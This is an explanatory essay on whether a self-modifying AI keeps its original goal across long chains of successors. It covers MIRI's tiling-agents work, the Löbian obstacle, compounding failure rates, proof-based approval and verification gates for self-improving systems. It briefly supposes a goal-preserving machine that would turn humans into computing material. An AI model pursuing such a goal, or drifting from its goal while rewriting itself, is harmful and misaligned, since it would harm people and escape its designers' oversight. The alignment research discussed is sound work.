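# Decay of Trust Across Long Chains of Self-Modifying Successors

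## Chains of successors and what it means to trust one

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues a goal and can change its own code. If a change makes it better at programming, it can then make changes that were beyond it before, and this can repeat for a great many rounds. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that this feedback might end in an "intelligence explosion". This raises the question of whether the last version will still pursue the first version's goal. An agent may be almost certain that each new version will keep the goal, but a small doubt repeated over a billion versions seems to leave very little confidence in the last one.

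Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. A *successor* is the agent that an earlier agent builds or turns itself into, and a *chain of successors* is a sequence of agents in which each one is the successor of the one before.

### Building another agent and rewriting oneself

For this problem, editing one's own code and building a new machine amount to the same thing. An agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. It may overwrite its own memory, or it may load a new program onto a new machine and switch itself off. Either way, some program runs afterwards with the power to act, and the agent has to decide beforehand whether it wants that program to run. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) starts from such an agent, which sees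 its own future versions as an ordinary part of its environment.

One could still give the agent a special rule for self-modification, such as a standing permission to become any program that it recognises as a copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had considered designs like this with his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, and he explained his concern about them in the discussion under Fallenstein's 2012 post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. If the agent built a copy of itself from transistors, the special rule would not cover the copy, because building it counts as an action in the world and not as a change to the self. The agent would then trust one program and distrust an identical one because of an arbitrary distinction. Using one rule for every successor removes that distinction.

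*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a still finer division. Its basic unit is the "agent-moment", an agent at the instant of a single decision, and it treats an agent that lasts through time as a collection of these. On this view, even a program that never changes its own code faces a mild version of the problem, since it has to rely on its future self.

### What it means to keep a goal

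A successor preserves its predecessor's goal if it pursues the same outcomes. It may reach them by methods the predecessor never thought of and hold quite different beliefs. Nearly everything about the agent can change, and much of it should if the successor is to be an improvement.

In MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked on the problem, argued that human self-modification is very slight. She was answering Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, who had raised a version of an objection people sometimes make, that the worry is overblown because human beings learn and change all their lives without feeling that they lose hold of what they care about. People do change their convictions, and a committed environmentalist may come to think environmentalism misguided, but they don't become "committed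 triangularists", convinced that morality demands triangular tools. Human values stay within that narrow band because of a brain architecture that no one has yet been able to alter, whereas an agent with access to its own code could alter the equivalent. Muehlhauser offered his own change from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism as an example, since his brain ran the same basic learning algorithms throughout.

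This answer seems right, but it shows only that the human case is poor evidence that goals survive deep changes, which is not evidence that they fail to survive.

Preserving a goal is also a separate matter from having a good one. Fallenstein's example of a dangerous machine is one whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and which would come to treat humans as a source of atoms for more computers. A chain of successors that preserved that goal for a billion generations would be a perfect success by the standard used here. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists three distinct challenges: pursuing a given goal reliably, choosing a beneficial goal, and correcting mistakes. The chain problem belongs to the first, though the third will turn out to bear on it too.

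Fallenstein's 2012 post reduces the problem to a simple game. A player starts with a score of one. In each round, Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter stories, shows the player the source code of a program. The player can take the winnings and stop, self-destruct and lose everything, or double the score and continue. A player who doubles hands control to the program just shown, which faces the same choice in the next round about a new program that Quirrell has picked. If it doubles too, the new program makes the choice after that.

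Quirrell will make the player self-destruct if he can, so a program is safe to accept only if it refrains from self-destructing on its own turn and accepts only programs that meet the same condition, and so on without end. Approving a successor is therefore partly approving how it will choose its own successors. The game leaves out a lot, as Fallenstein acknowledges. Programs are either safe or unsafe, so the player never has to weigh a slightly better successor against a slightly worse one, and self-destruction is final. These simplifications make the game easy to analyse, but a defender of long chains might want to reject several of them.

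### Why the first agent cannot check the millionth

Fallenstein illustrates the difficulty by numbering the agents. AI number 1 must decide whether to build AI number 2. It cares about where the chain leads, so it has to reason about AI number 1,000,000, which AI number 999,999 will design. AI number 1 cannot read the millionth agent's code, because no one has written it yet.

In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein explains why she thinks an agent can't judge a rewrite by testing it, although many engineering questions can be answered by building a sample, trying it under many conditions and counting the failures. The agent needs to know whether a rewrite it considers early on will still have the intended results once its descendants are far more intelligent and have spread through the solar system and beyond. A small early agent doesn't have the resources to simulate that, and it can't collect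 many independent examples and average them.

Prediction fails for a different reason, which would hold even for an agent with plenty of time. If the parent could work out in advance exactly what its successor would do in every situation, it could do those things itself, and the successor would not be any smarter. As Soares and Fallenstein tell it, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the *Vingean principle* in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The name honours the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter mind will do. To satisfy the principle, a theory must allow an agent to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions.

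Yudkowsky also restated the principle in terms of counting cases, in the discussion under Fallenstein's post. Suppose a parent checks its child by going through every possible sensor state, action and state of the world. A child whose sensors record just 40 bits has about a trillion possible sensor states, and each further bit doubles the number. A parent that can check a trillion cases can therefore fully check a child with at most 40 bits of input, even before counting actions and states of the world. Case-by-case checking generally forces each child to be logarithmically smaller than its parent, so the successors shrink to nothing in a few steps.

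The parent can still reason about its successor in general terms. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can still expect the grandmaster to win, because the novice knows something about what the moves are for. Similarly, a parent might establish that *whatever* its successor does, it will have checked that the result serves the goal. Soares and Fallenstein compare two military machines to show how much harder this is than ordinary software checking. Present-day methods might verify that a "smart" drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general that runs a whole war has far more freedom and could use many more strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

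The Vingean principle also poses a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells an agent to maximise *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the values it places on possible outcomes. Fallenstein and Soares object, in a summary that MIRI published as *New report* (2015), that this framework violates the principle. In the textbook form of the theory, the agent works out the consequences of each option, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor then does. Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that reason by formal proof, which can establish facts about all of a successor's actions at once, though they conceded that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

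The game with Professor Quirrell shows why the principle still matters for small steps. AI number 2 could differ from AI number 1 by a single line of code, which AI number 1 might understand completely. But AI number 2 will go on to approve other successors, and by accepting it, AI number 1 accepts its judgement about programs that neither of them has seen.

### Three kinds of trust

In ordinary speech, trusting a successor means being confident that it will keep pursuing one's goal. Researchers have defined this precisely in three ways, and an argument that works for one definition can fail for another.

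The oldest of the three is trust by proof. The reference entry *Tiling Agents*, last edited by Mateusz Bagiński in 2024, describes it for agents that reason in a deterministic logical system and share the same axioms. An agent trusts its successors if it can formally prove that whatever they conclude will be true. In Fallenstein's toy version, an AI takes an action only when it has a proof that the action leads to a good outcome. Even to approve a successor that follows the same rule and likes the same outcomes, the AI has to get from "my successor will have *proved* that its action is good" to "its action will *be* good". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks that step in general.

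Trust by probability is a weaker requirement than trust by proof because it doesn't require certainty. A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is, with 1 for certainty. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened, for example that step 50 goes wrong given that the first 49 went right. The higher the probability an agent assigns to its successor staying on goal, the more it trusts that successor. Fallenstein asks for "a reasonable probability" that an AI follows the same goals after billions of rewrites, and she would combine this with proof. The agent would prove that its successor behaves correctly on an ideal computer, then use probability for what the proof cannot cover, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware.

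Demski and colleagues define trust between a "trustor" and a "trustee": the trustor trusts the trustee when it does not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. Trust in this sense is defined only relative to a particular set of possible modifications. They use it to define *tiling*, in which a design approves further agents of the same design, much as tiles repeat across a floor. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, where the available modifications include some that would remove the properties. They have proved some first theorems about when this happens.

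An agent trusts a successor, in the sense of Demski and colleagues, when it doesn't want to modify it, which is different from thinking the successor is likely to stay on goal. Suppose an agent believes a successor is 99.9 per cent likely to stay on goal, but knows of a repair with no drawbacks that would raise the figure to 99.99. The agent would rather make the repair, so it doesn't trust the successor in this sense. Now suppose a successor has only a 60 per cent chance of staying on goal, and every change the agent knows how to make would lower that chance. The agent will leave this successor alone, and so counts as trusting it, though few people would find the situation reassuring. Because this kind of trust depends only on how a successor compares with the available alternatives, it can hold at every link of a chain that is unlikely to stay on goal.

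Trust by proof can also fail, because a proof is only as reliable as its axioms. An agent with a false axiom might prove that an unsafe successor is safe and trust it completely, which could lead to disaster.

### The chance and the confidence

That last case depends on the difference between the actual chance that a chain stays on goal and the first agent's confidence that it will.

The actual chance for a chain is the share of chains, all begun with the same agent and the same procedure for approving successors, that are still on goal at generation *n*. It is defined over many chains because any given successor, leaving hardware faults aside, either has a fatal flaw or doesn't. The same code with the same inputs does the same thing every time, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, expects self-modification to happen, at least in its early stages, inside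 the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip. The approval procedure can still have a chance of error strictly between 0 and 1, because it will let through some bad successors over the range of designs and circumstances it might meet.

An agent's confidence depends on the agent and what it knows. Demski and colleagues state that the probabilities in their formulas are an agent's subjective beliefs "rather than objective facts of the situation". Confidence can exceed the chance, as it does for the agent with a false axiom, or fall short of it. For example, an agent might have an approval procedure that never makes a mistake but be unable to establish this, in which case its doubts would grow along a chain that was never in danger. Agents in the same chain can also differ in their confidence about it, since AI number 500 may have learned that the first 499 steps went well, while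 AI number 1 had to decide without that information.

The *survival probability*, the probability that no step up to generation *n* has failed, can likewise be read as a chance or as a degree of confidence. It equals the probability that generation *n* is on goal only if no later successor repairs an earlier failure.

Yudkowsky wanted proof-like reasoning to keep each self-modification from adding a significant "conditionally independent" part to the total probability of catastrophic failure. This part is a risk that arises afresh at every step, however well the earlier steps went. If a chain carries such a risk, a billion steps give a billion chances to fail. Must a long chain of self-modifying successors carry this risk, so that the goal is very likely to be lost eventually, or is the first agent just unable to rule out that loss?

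## The compounding argument and its premises

In January 2013, Yudkowsky argued that a chain need not carry this risk, but that one that does will almost certainly lose the goal. He made the argument in a comment under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post that Kaj Sotala co-wrote about the Singularity Institute (SI), MIRI's earlier name. The post objected that SI was working towards a mathematically perfect design while groups with messier designs would probably build a powerful AI first, so even imperfect safety measures for messy designs were worth having. If SI had only a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, the post argued, a strategy that offered 40 per cent safety and had a 40 per cent chance of working would be better, because the product is 16 per cent.

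Yudkowsky answered that the 40 per cent was an illusion. Over a billion self-modifications, he wrote, "any conditionally independent probability will sum to ~1". People who settle for an approach that seems 40 per cent likely to work therefore face a probability of doom close to 1, when they think it is 0.6. He added that avoiding this kind of risk would not make a design completely safe, but that failing to avoid it would be fatal.

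His June statement, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, is milder. There he objects only to a "significant" risk of this kind at each step, and only for modifications that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that affects how an agent represents or interprets its goals.

### The arithmetic

Let ε be the *conditional failure rate*, the probability that a step fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. To survive two steps, a chain has to get through the first, which has probability 1 − ε, and then get through the second given that it got through the first, which again has probability 1 − ε. The chain rule of probability extends this to any length. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If ε is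 the same at every step, the product consists of *n* equal factors:

survival probability after *n* steps = (1 − ε)^n

When ε is small, 1 − ε is very nearly e^(−ε), where e ≈ 2.718, so the survival probability is very nearly e^(−εn), which depends only on the product εn. Setting this equal to one half gives the chain's half-life, n ≈ 0.693/ε. The chance of survival is about a half after that many steps, a quarter after twice as many, and so on, as in radioactive decay.

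| ε per step | Half-life in steps | Survival after a million steps | Survival after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 37% | e^(−1000) |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 69 billion | 99.999% | 99% |

An error rate of one in a million per step is tiny by most engineering standards, but over a billion steps it leaves a survival probability of about e^(−1000), which has 434 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion steps, ε has to be about 10^(−11), or one in 100 billion. Fallenstein gave the same figure in her interview with MIRI, though she said that keeping below it at every step would be sufficient but "not really necessary".

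The table also shows that Yudkowsky's "any" in January was too strong. A conditionally independent risk of one in 100 billion per step adds up to only about 1 per cent over a billion steps. "Any" is correct for a chain that never ends, because no fixed ε above zero is small enough to keep the total risk low. For a chain of known length n, his "significant" from June can naturally be read as meaning that εn is not small compared with 1.

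His scepticism about the 40 per cent looks more reasonable given the formula. For a 40 per cent chance of surviving a billion steps, ε has to be about 9 × 10^(−10). Lowering the target from 99 per cent to 40 per cent therefore raises the error allowed per step by a factor of only about 90. At 5 × 10^(−9) the chance of survival is already below 1 per cent, so ε varies by a factor of less than 500 between near-certain success and near-certain failure. An engineer who can't estimate the error per step to within several powers of ten has no particular reason to think it falls inside that range.

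A designer could also arrive at 40 per cent by being 40 per cent confident that a design has no recurring flaw at all and 60 per cent confident that it has one. The forecast for a billion steps is then still about 40 per cent, and it doesn't depend on ε. Yudkowsky thought this confidence would be misplaced for the messy designs under discussion, but that is a judgement about those designs and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

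The numbers also strengthen Fallenstein's case against relying on tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100 billion takes about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. The June post rules out statistical testing, such as measuring a program's average score on a set of test problems, for potentially catastrophic modifications.

Nobody has measured ε over chains anywhere near this long. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which alignment-related outcomes shifted over a limited sequence of updates, and treats the behaviour of longer sequences as an open question. It also gives a reason to expect new risk at each step: once a system has revised the mechanism that chooses its successors, any guarantee that held for the old mechanism needs checking again. *Evolutionary Safety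 of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) says evaluators should distinguish the rate of risk (here ε) from cumulative exposure (here *n*), since a system with more harmful incidents may just have had more opportunities to fail.

### Two readings of "trusted to within ε"

When an agent trusts each of its successors "to within ε", this can mean that ε is the conditional failure rate, as in the derivation above. The decay is then exact, because the formula is the chain rule with equal factors.

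Even on this reading, it matters whether ε is the error rate itself or an upper limit on it. An agent often knows only that its error rate is at most ε. In that case, (1 − ε)^n is the survival probability it can guarantee, and the true probability may be anywhere from there to 1. Concluding that the chain is doomed requires a lower limit above zero on the risk at every step. A careful approval procedure usually gives an upper limit, from which it follows only that the agent can't rule out the loss.

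On the other reading, ε is each step's overall failure probability, averaged over all the ways the earlier steps might have gone. This doesn't specify how failures at different steps are related, and that relationship matters a great deal.

If a million chains each run for a thousand steps and ε is one in a thousand, the approval procedure fails in 1,000 chains at each step. This count treats every step as a test of the procedure, including steps in chains that have already lost the goal.

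- If the same 1,000 chains fail at every step, the other 999,000 never fail, and the total failure probability is 0.1 per cent, which is just ε.
- If a different 1,000 chains fail at each step, the thousand steps between them use up all the chains, and every one fails somewhere.
- If the failures are independent, about 63 per cent of the chains fail at least once.

In general, the total probability of failure is at least ε, because any chain that fails at the first step counts as a failure. It is at most nε, or 1 if nε exceeds 1, because the total is largest when no chain fails at more than one step. For a billion steps, each with an overall error of one in a million, the total can be anything from one in a million to certainty.

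An agent that reasons by proof comes close to the case in which the same chains fail at every step. Its axioms are either true or false for the whole chain, so doubt about them counts only once. This property attracted Yudkowsky to proofs, and his phrase "conditionally independent" shows that he meant the conditional reading of ε for everything else.

The same choice between readings arises in recent work on self-improving software. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, which a "gate" accepts or rejects. Over an endless run, the gate's rates of wrongly accepting unsafe changes must have a finite sum, and its rates of accepting good changes must have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. Any fixed error rate above zero breaks the first condition, and then,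 according to the paper, unsafe modifications accumulate. That follows if the gate's mistakes at different steps are independent. If they have a common cause, as when the same 1,000 chains in a million fail every time, the sum grows without limit while 99.9 per cent of chains never accept an unsafe change.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts the conditional reading. A Gödel machine is an older design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The part of their system that proposes changes learns from earlier results, so a test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on average over all possible histories could be much less reliable in the history the system has actually reached. They therefore require each test's error rate to hold given everything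 that has happened so far. With a finite total error budget, this limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. They say their short demonstration doesn't establish that the error rates hold over long runs.

### Five premises

To get from a small ε to the near-certain loss of the goal takes five premises:

1. The chain has many steps.
2. The error per step does not shrink as the chain goes on.
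3. Survival teaches nothing: a chain that has come through a thousand steps is no safer at the next one than a new chain would be.
4. Failure is permanent, so that no later successor and no outside party restores the goal.
5. Failure is all or nothing: each successor either has the goal or has lost it.

Premises 2 and 3 together make ε constant in the formula, so assuming a fixed conditional failure rate means assuming both. Each premise could fail for a different reason. Later successors may check rewrites better than earlier ones, and if the error rate shrinks fast enough, even an endless chain can have a small total probability of failure. A long run of successes may also be evidence that the chain never had a flaw, which lowers the conditional failure rate even without any improvement in checking.

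The formula holds without premises 4 and 5, but they affect what one can conclude from it. Without premise 4, the survival probability is no longer the probability that the last version has the goal. Without premise 5, the survival probability may be a poor guide to how much of value is left, since successors can be slightly worse instead of broken.

The first premise is the one people most often take for granted. In the discussion of the June post, Yudkowsky told a commenter named Jonah that some modifications might be large, but many gains could come from small ones. He wanted a design in which a small change requires rechecking only a small part of the agent. That is a good reason to want the option of many steps, but it doesn't establish that an agent has to take them. Jonah later asked why an AI would need billions of sequential self-modifications when humans get by without them. Yudkowsky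 answered only Jonah's other question, about why the paper's model should be relevant to the AIs that people might really build.

The value of *n* also depends on what counts as self-modification. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford and a critic of MIRI's approach, pointed out in the same discussion that nearly any form of learning is a kind of self-modification, so existing AI programs modify themselves all the time. By that definition, *n* is already huge and most of the steps are harmless. The argument applies to the steps that could lose the goal, and replacing one sorting routine with a faster one probably isn't one of them. Splitting one large change into a thousand small ones doesn't reduce the total risk unless the error per change falls by more than a factor of a thousand.

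Jonah also suggested keeping the chain short. People could build a limited AI and have it work out how to keep goals stable, or solve the problem together with an AI of less than human ability. Yudkowsky answered that things that look easy in AI tend to have hidden difficulties that appear only when someone tries to write the code. That may be true, but it applies to his own approach too, and a short chain under human supervision at least avoids the multiplication by a billion.

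### The emulated researcher

Steinhardt objected to MIRI's programme on the grounds that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without running into paradoxes of logic, and he saw no reason to expect an AI to be different. Another commenter replied that fairly reliable prediction is good enough only while a single failure can't ruin all the other predictions. Steinhardt answered that any agent that fragile would probably not function for long anyway, and the commenter said that this was the point. A person who misjudges how they will act in one situation can still be roughly right on average, but an agent that misjudges a change to its own decision-making may get every later situation wrong, so it needs much more reliable predictions just to keep working.

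Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment to find out where she and Steinhardt disagreed. In it, a *whole-brain emulation* of Steinhardt, a computer simulation of his brain detailed enough to think as he does, wants to become superintelligent while keeping his values, so that it can save the world. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which ones are safe.

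She expected that the emulation would either fail, ending up with very different values or not working at all, or stop making changes long before the billionth. It would stop if it thought hard about how much confidence each change requires and how much ordinary reasoning can supply. The only way she knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes was to use computer-verified formal proofs.

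To illustrate the second outcome, suppose the emulation can be 99.999 per cent sure that each change preserves its values, which is more than most people could honestly claim for any judgement about their own minds. Under the five premises, it can make about 1,000 changes before its chance of having kept its values falls below 99 per cent, and about 69,000 before the chance falls below a half. An emulation that knows this will stop somewhere in the thousands. For an agent that can stop, the compounding argument limits how many changes it should make, and the agent is bound to lose its values only if it keeps going past that limit.

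Fallenstein's expectation depends on the premises that careful human reasoning has some rate of error and that this rate doesn't fall much as the changes go on. The second premise is open to doubt, because she says in passing that the human reasoning would "eventually" become transhuman, and an emulation that grows more capable might also grow more careful. She acknowledged that a convincing case for safe self-modification by ordinary reasoning would make her think the logical obstacles less important. Yudkowsky made the point more cautiously when he told Jonah that humans don't make billions of sequential self-modifications, so they can't serve as proof that human-quality reasoning is good enough for it. For the same reason, the human example doesn't prove that such reasoning is inadequate.

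Steinhardt did not accept the wager. He said that the safety of emulations did not describe their disagreement well, but he agreed with Fallenstein's next guess at his position, which was that the human example makes it likely that some form of reasoning is closer to human thought than to formal logic, escapes Löb's theorem, and is safe enough for a self-modifying AI. His main objection was to the evidence behind MIRI's case for studying Löb's theorem. He found the case very abstract and thought it unintuitive that human reasoning would ever meet such an obstacle. He also said that MIRI had produced no concrete example of a system that did, and that the examples he knew from his own work in AI and software verification suggested the opposite.

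This objection has force. Fallenstein conceded that she couldn't write down a self-rewriting general AI that runs into the obstacle, explaining that she couldn't write down any general AI at all. But the objection mostly applies to one proposed remedy. According to the compounding argument, each step needs an extremely low conditional failure rate. Löb's theorem matters only when an agent tries to achieve that rate by proof. Someone who dismissed the theorem entirely would still need another source of confidence that the rate is that low.

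Steinhardt also responded to the compounding itself. In his first reply on the subject, he proposed using a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. If a design links its failures in this way, so that each step towards failure comes with a balancing chance of a step away from it, the total failure probability can stay bounded over very long periods, even with substantial randomness at every step. This directly challenges the idea that each step brings a separate risk. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein accepted that martingales would allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but maintained that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence.

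A third commenter gave an example that bears on how reliable each rewrite must be. A robot arm in a box is baking a cake, and the box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI can also rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the puppy is in danger or the AI is merely unable to improve itself. The answer depends on what risk the module treats as negligible. Most people would accept one in a million for a single plan. But if each rewrite really carried that much risk and the AI made a billion of them, the puppy would almost certainly die.

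Steinhardt's most concrete contribution was a sketch of how an agent might check its rewrites. Suppose the agent is a simple program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its picture of the world and calculates a score. It wants to replace its procedure for choosing actions with one that will, after some finite time, always score higher. There is probably no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary procedure does this, but the agent can pick a replacement that is easy to analyse. For example, it can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that could conceivably happen. A computer can then settle the resulting finite problem. The agent will miss some rewrites that are safe but not provably so, but Steinhardt didn't think this a great loss, because such techniques already work well on fairly complex systems.

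An agent that accepts only the rewrites it can settle in this way doesn't rely on careful judgement a billion times over, so Steinhardt and Fallenstein were closer on this point than their tone suggested. Fallenstein acknowledged this when she replied that MIRI's work had started from demanding a proof with each rewrite. Her remaining doubt was about what the proof has to cover. Steinhardt's method analyses what a particular program does, much as one might show that a loop ends because a counter goes down each time round. Fallenstein didn't see how it would extend to a successor's judgement about the programs it will write.

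## What formal proof preserves along a chain

Despite Fallenstein's doubt, proof attracts people who worry about long chains, because it changes how the risks at different steps are related.

### One doubt shared by every step

Suppose every agent in a chain approves a successor only after proving, from one fixed set of axioms, that the successor will serve the goal. Valid reasoning never leads from true axioms to a false conclusion, so if the axioms are true, every approval is correct, however long the chain is. Doubt about the axioms therefore does not compound with each step.

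Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms misdescribe the machine the agents run on and, as a worst case, that a false axiom always ruins the chain. Suppose also that each step carries a 10^(−15) chance that a hardware fault corrupts the successor unnoticed. The probability that the chain survives *n* steps is then 0.99 × (1 − 10^(−15))^n, which is 99 per cent after one step and 98.9999 per cent after a billion. If each step instead carried a fresh 1 per cent risk of failure, the chain would be more likely than not to have failed after 69 steps.

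The hardware error still compounds, so it has to be tiny. At 10^(−12) per step, survival falls to 98.9 per cent after a billion steps, and at 10^(−9) it falls to about 36 per cent.

Mathematicians already rely on the same effect. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced a computer-checked proof of that theorem, which the company's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all were right would be about one in seven trillion. But the program Lean checked every line, and Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who trusts Lean and the axioms can trust the result, however long the proof is.

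The author of the proof doesn't have to be reliable either. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker, a small program that people have verified separately, rejects invalid proofs. A self-modifying agent could likewise take suggested rewrites from a very unreliable source, provided that a sound checker screened them before they changed its code.

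A proof also depends on its assumptions, and some of these may change along the chain. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran. If every successor uses the same runtime, such a flaw is one shared risk. If each generation writes a better runtime or designs a faster chip, each needs a new description of its machine, which may be wrong in a new way. If a thousand such descriptions each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, the chain's chance of survival would be 0.004 per cent. Proof turns many risks into one only while the assumptions stay the same, and an agent trying to improve itself has good reasons to change some of them.

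### Löb's theorem

The agents reason in a formal system T, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons in T would like to rely on T's soundness and say of any statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true". But *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that if T includes ordinary arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove.

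Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Adding the axiom "φ is false" to T gives a new system that can prove that T does not prove φ. But the new system is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T does prove φ.

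Fallenstein's toy AI acts only when T proves that the action leads to a good outcome. This AI could be a parent considering whether to build a child with the same rule.

1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that the child will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* leads to a good outcome.
2. To approve the child, the parent has to prove that whatever the child does *will* lead to a good outcome.
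3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if T proves that *b* leads to a good outcome, then it does", for every action *b* that the child might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can supply this for a particular *b* only if T already proves that *b* leads to a good outcome.

The parent would therefore have to prove each of the child's possible actions good individually, which violates the Vingean principle. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

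The child may still be safe. If T is sound, a billion generations of such agents would never take a bad action, and a human who believes that T is sound can see this immediately. The parent can't prove this in T, so it refuses to build the child, whereas the compounding argument predicts that successors would gradually lose the goal.

Nik Weaver (2013) gives a simpler case in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. He imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine can't act on the report alone. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

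For an assistant this is only a nuisance, because the proof exists and is easy to check. A parent deciding whether to build a successor can't check the successor's proofs, because the successor will write them later, about situations the parent can't foresee.

### The telomere

A parent can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by giving its child a weaker system than its own. In a sequence of systems that begins with T₀, T₁ is T₀ with an added axiom scheme stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that T₄ is sound, so it can approve a child that uses T₄. That child can approve one that uses T₃. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor in this way.

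The shrinking supply of trust is called a *telomere*, after the stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide. Starting with a higher system doesn't remove the limit. A system above all the numbered ones, usually written T_ω, can prove each of them sound, but any child built by an agent that uses T_ω has to use a particular numbered system. From then on, trust can be passed down only finitely many more times.

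Each successor uses up one level of mathematical strength, but doubt about soundness does not grow. An agent that starts with T at level one billion can have at most a billion successors, and each parent has a complete proof that its child's system is sound. The added axioms bring no new doubt. If T₀ is sound then T₁ is too, because its one new assumption is true, and the same reasoning applies at every later level. So the 1 per cent doubt in the earlier example stays at 1 per cent.

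With a fixed error ε, by contrast, every step costs some confidence, and there is no last step.

If the length of a chain is roughly known in advance, I think the telomere is more of an inconvenience than an obstacle. The number 10^100 takes only a few characters to write, and an agent that started at that level would not run out of levels in any realistic future.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky described the aim as a decision pattern that reproduces both itself and its goal. A parent that can build only weaker children doesn't have such a pattern, however long its countdown is. He presented the work as identifying one possible problem with self-modifying agents and offering partial solutions.

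### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver considers a rule under which, if a sentence licenses an action, a proof that the sentence is *provable* licenses the action too. The machine can then act on its assistant's report. But the machine might prove that a sentence is either true or provable without being able to prove either half. The rule then doesn't license the action, even though both halves ought to.

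To fill the gap, Weaver adds the notion *assertible*. A sentence is assertible, roughly, if there is a perfect justification for it. In his system, a sentence always implies its own assertibility, but there is no general axiom that assertible sentences are true. Leaving that axiom out avoids the contradictions that a truth predicate would cause. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. In the awkward case, both halves now imply that the sentence is assertible, and the machine can act on that.

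Weaver also proved that if the original axioms are sound, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. The machine's trust again depends on one shared assumption. But the designer has to permit the machine to treat "assertible" as good enough, because the machine can't derive that permission.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper offers a way to hide the countdown, called *parametric polymorphism* after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. It replaces the series of numbered systems with one system that has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the system's special axioms, if κ is greater than zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

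The game with Professor Quirrell shows how this helps. Suppose an agent accepts a program only if it can prove that the program is safe for κ rounds, and it examines a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than zero, the successor survives its own round because it never chooses to self-destruct. It then hands control only to a program that the system has proved safe for κ rounds, and by the special axiom that program really is safe for κ − 1 rounds. The successor is therefore safe for κ rounds in total, so the parent can accept it even though both use exactly the same system.

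Someone outside the chain can replace κ with any number, such as a thousand or a trillion, and the guarantee remains true if the basic axioms are true. The agents themselves can't do this or even prove that κ is greater than zero, so as far as they can prove, the guarantee might cover no rounds at all. The method also works better for prohibitions than for achievements, because the argument starts from the case of zero rounds, where "no disaster within zero rounds" is trivially true but "a cure within zero rounds" is false.

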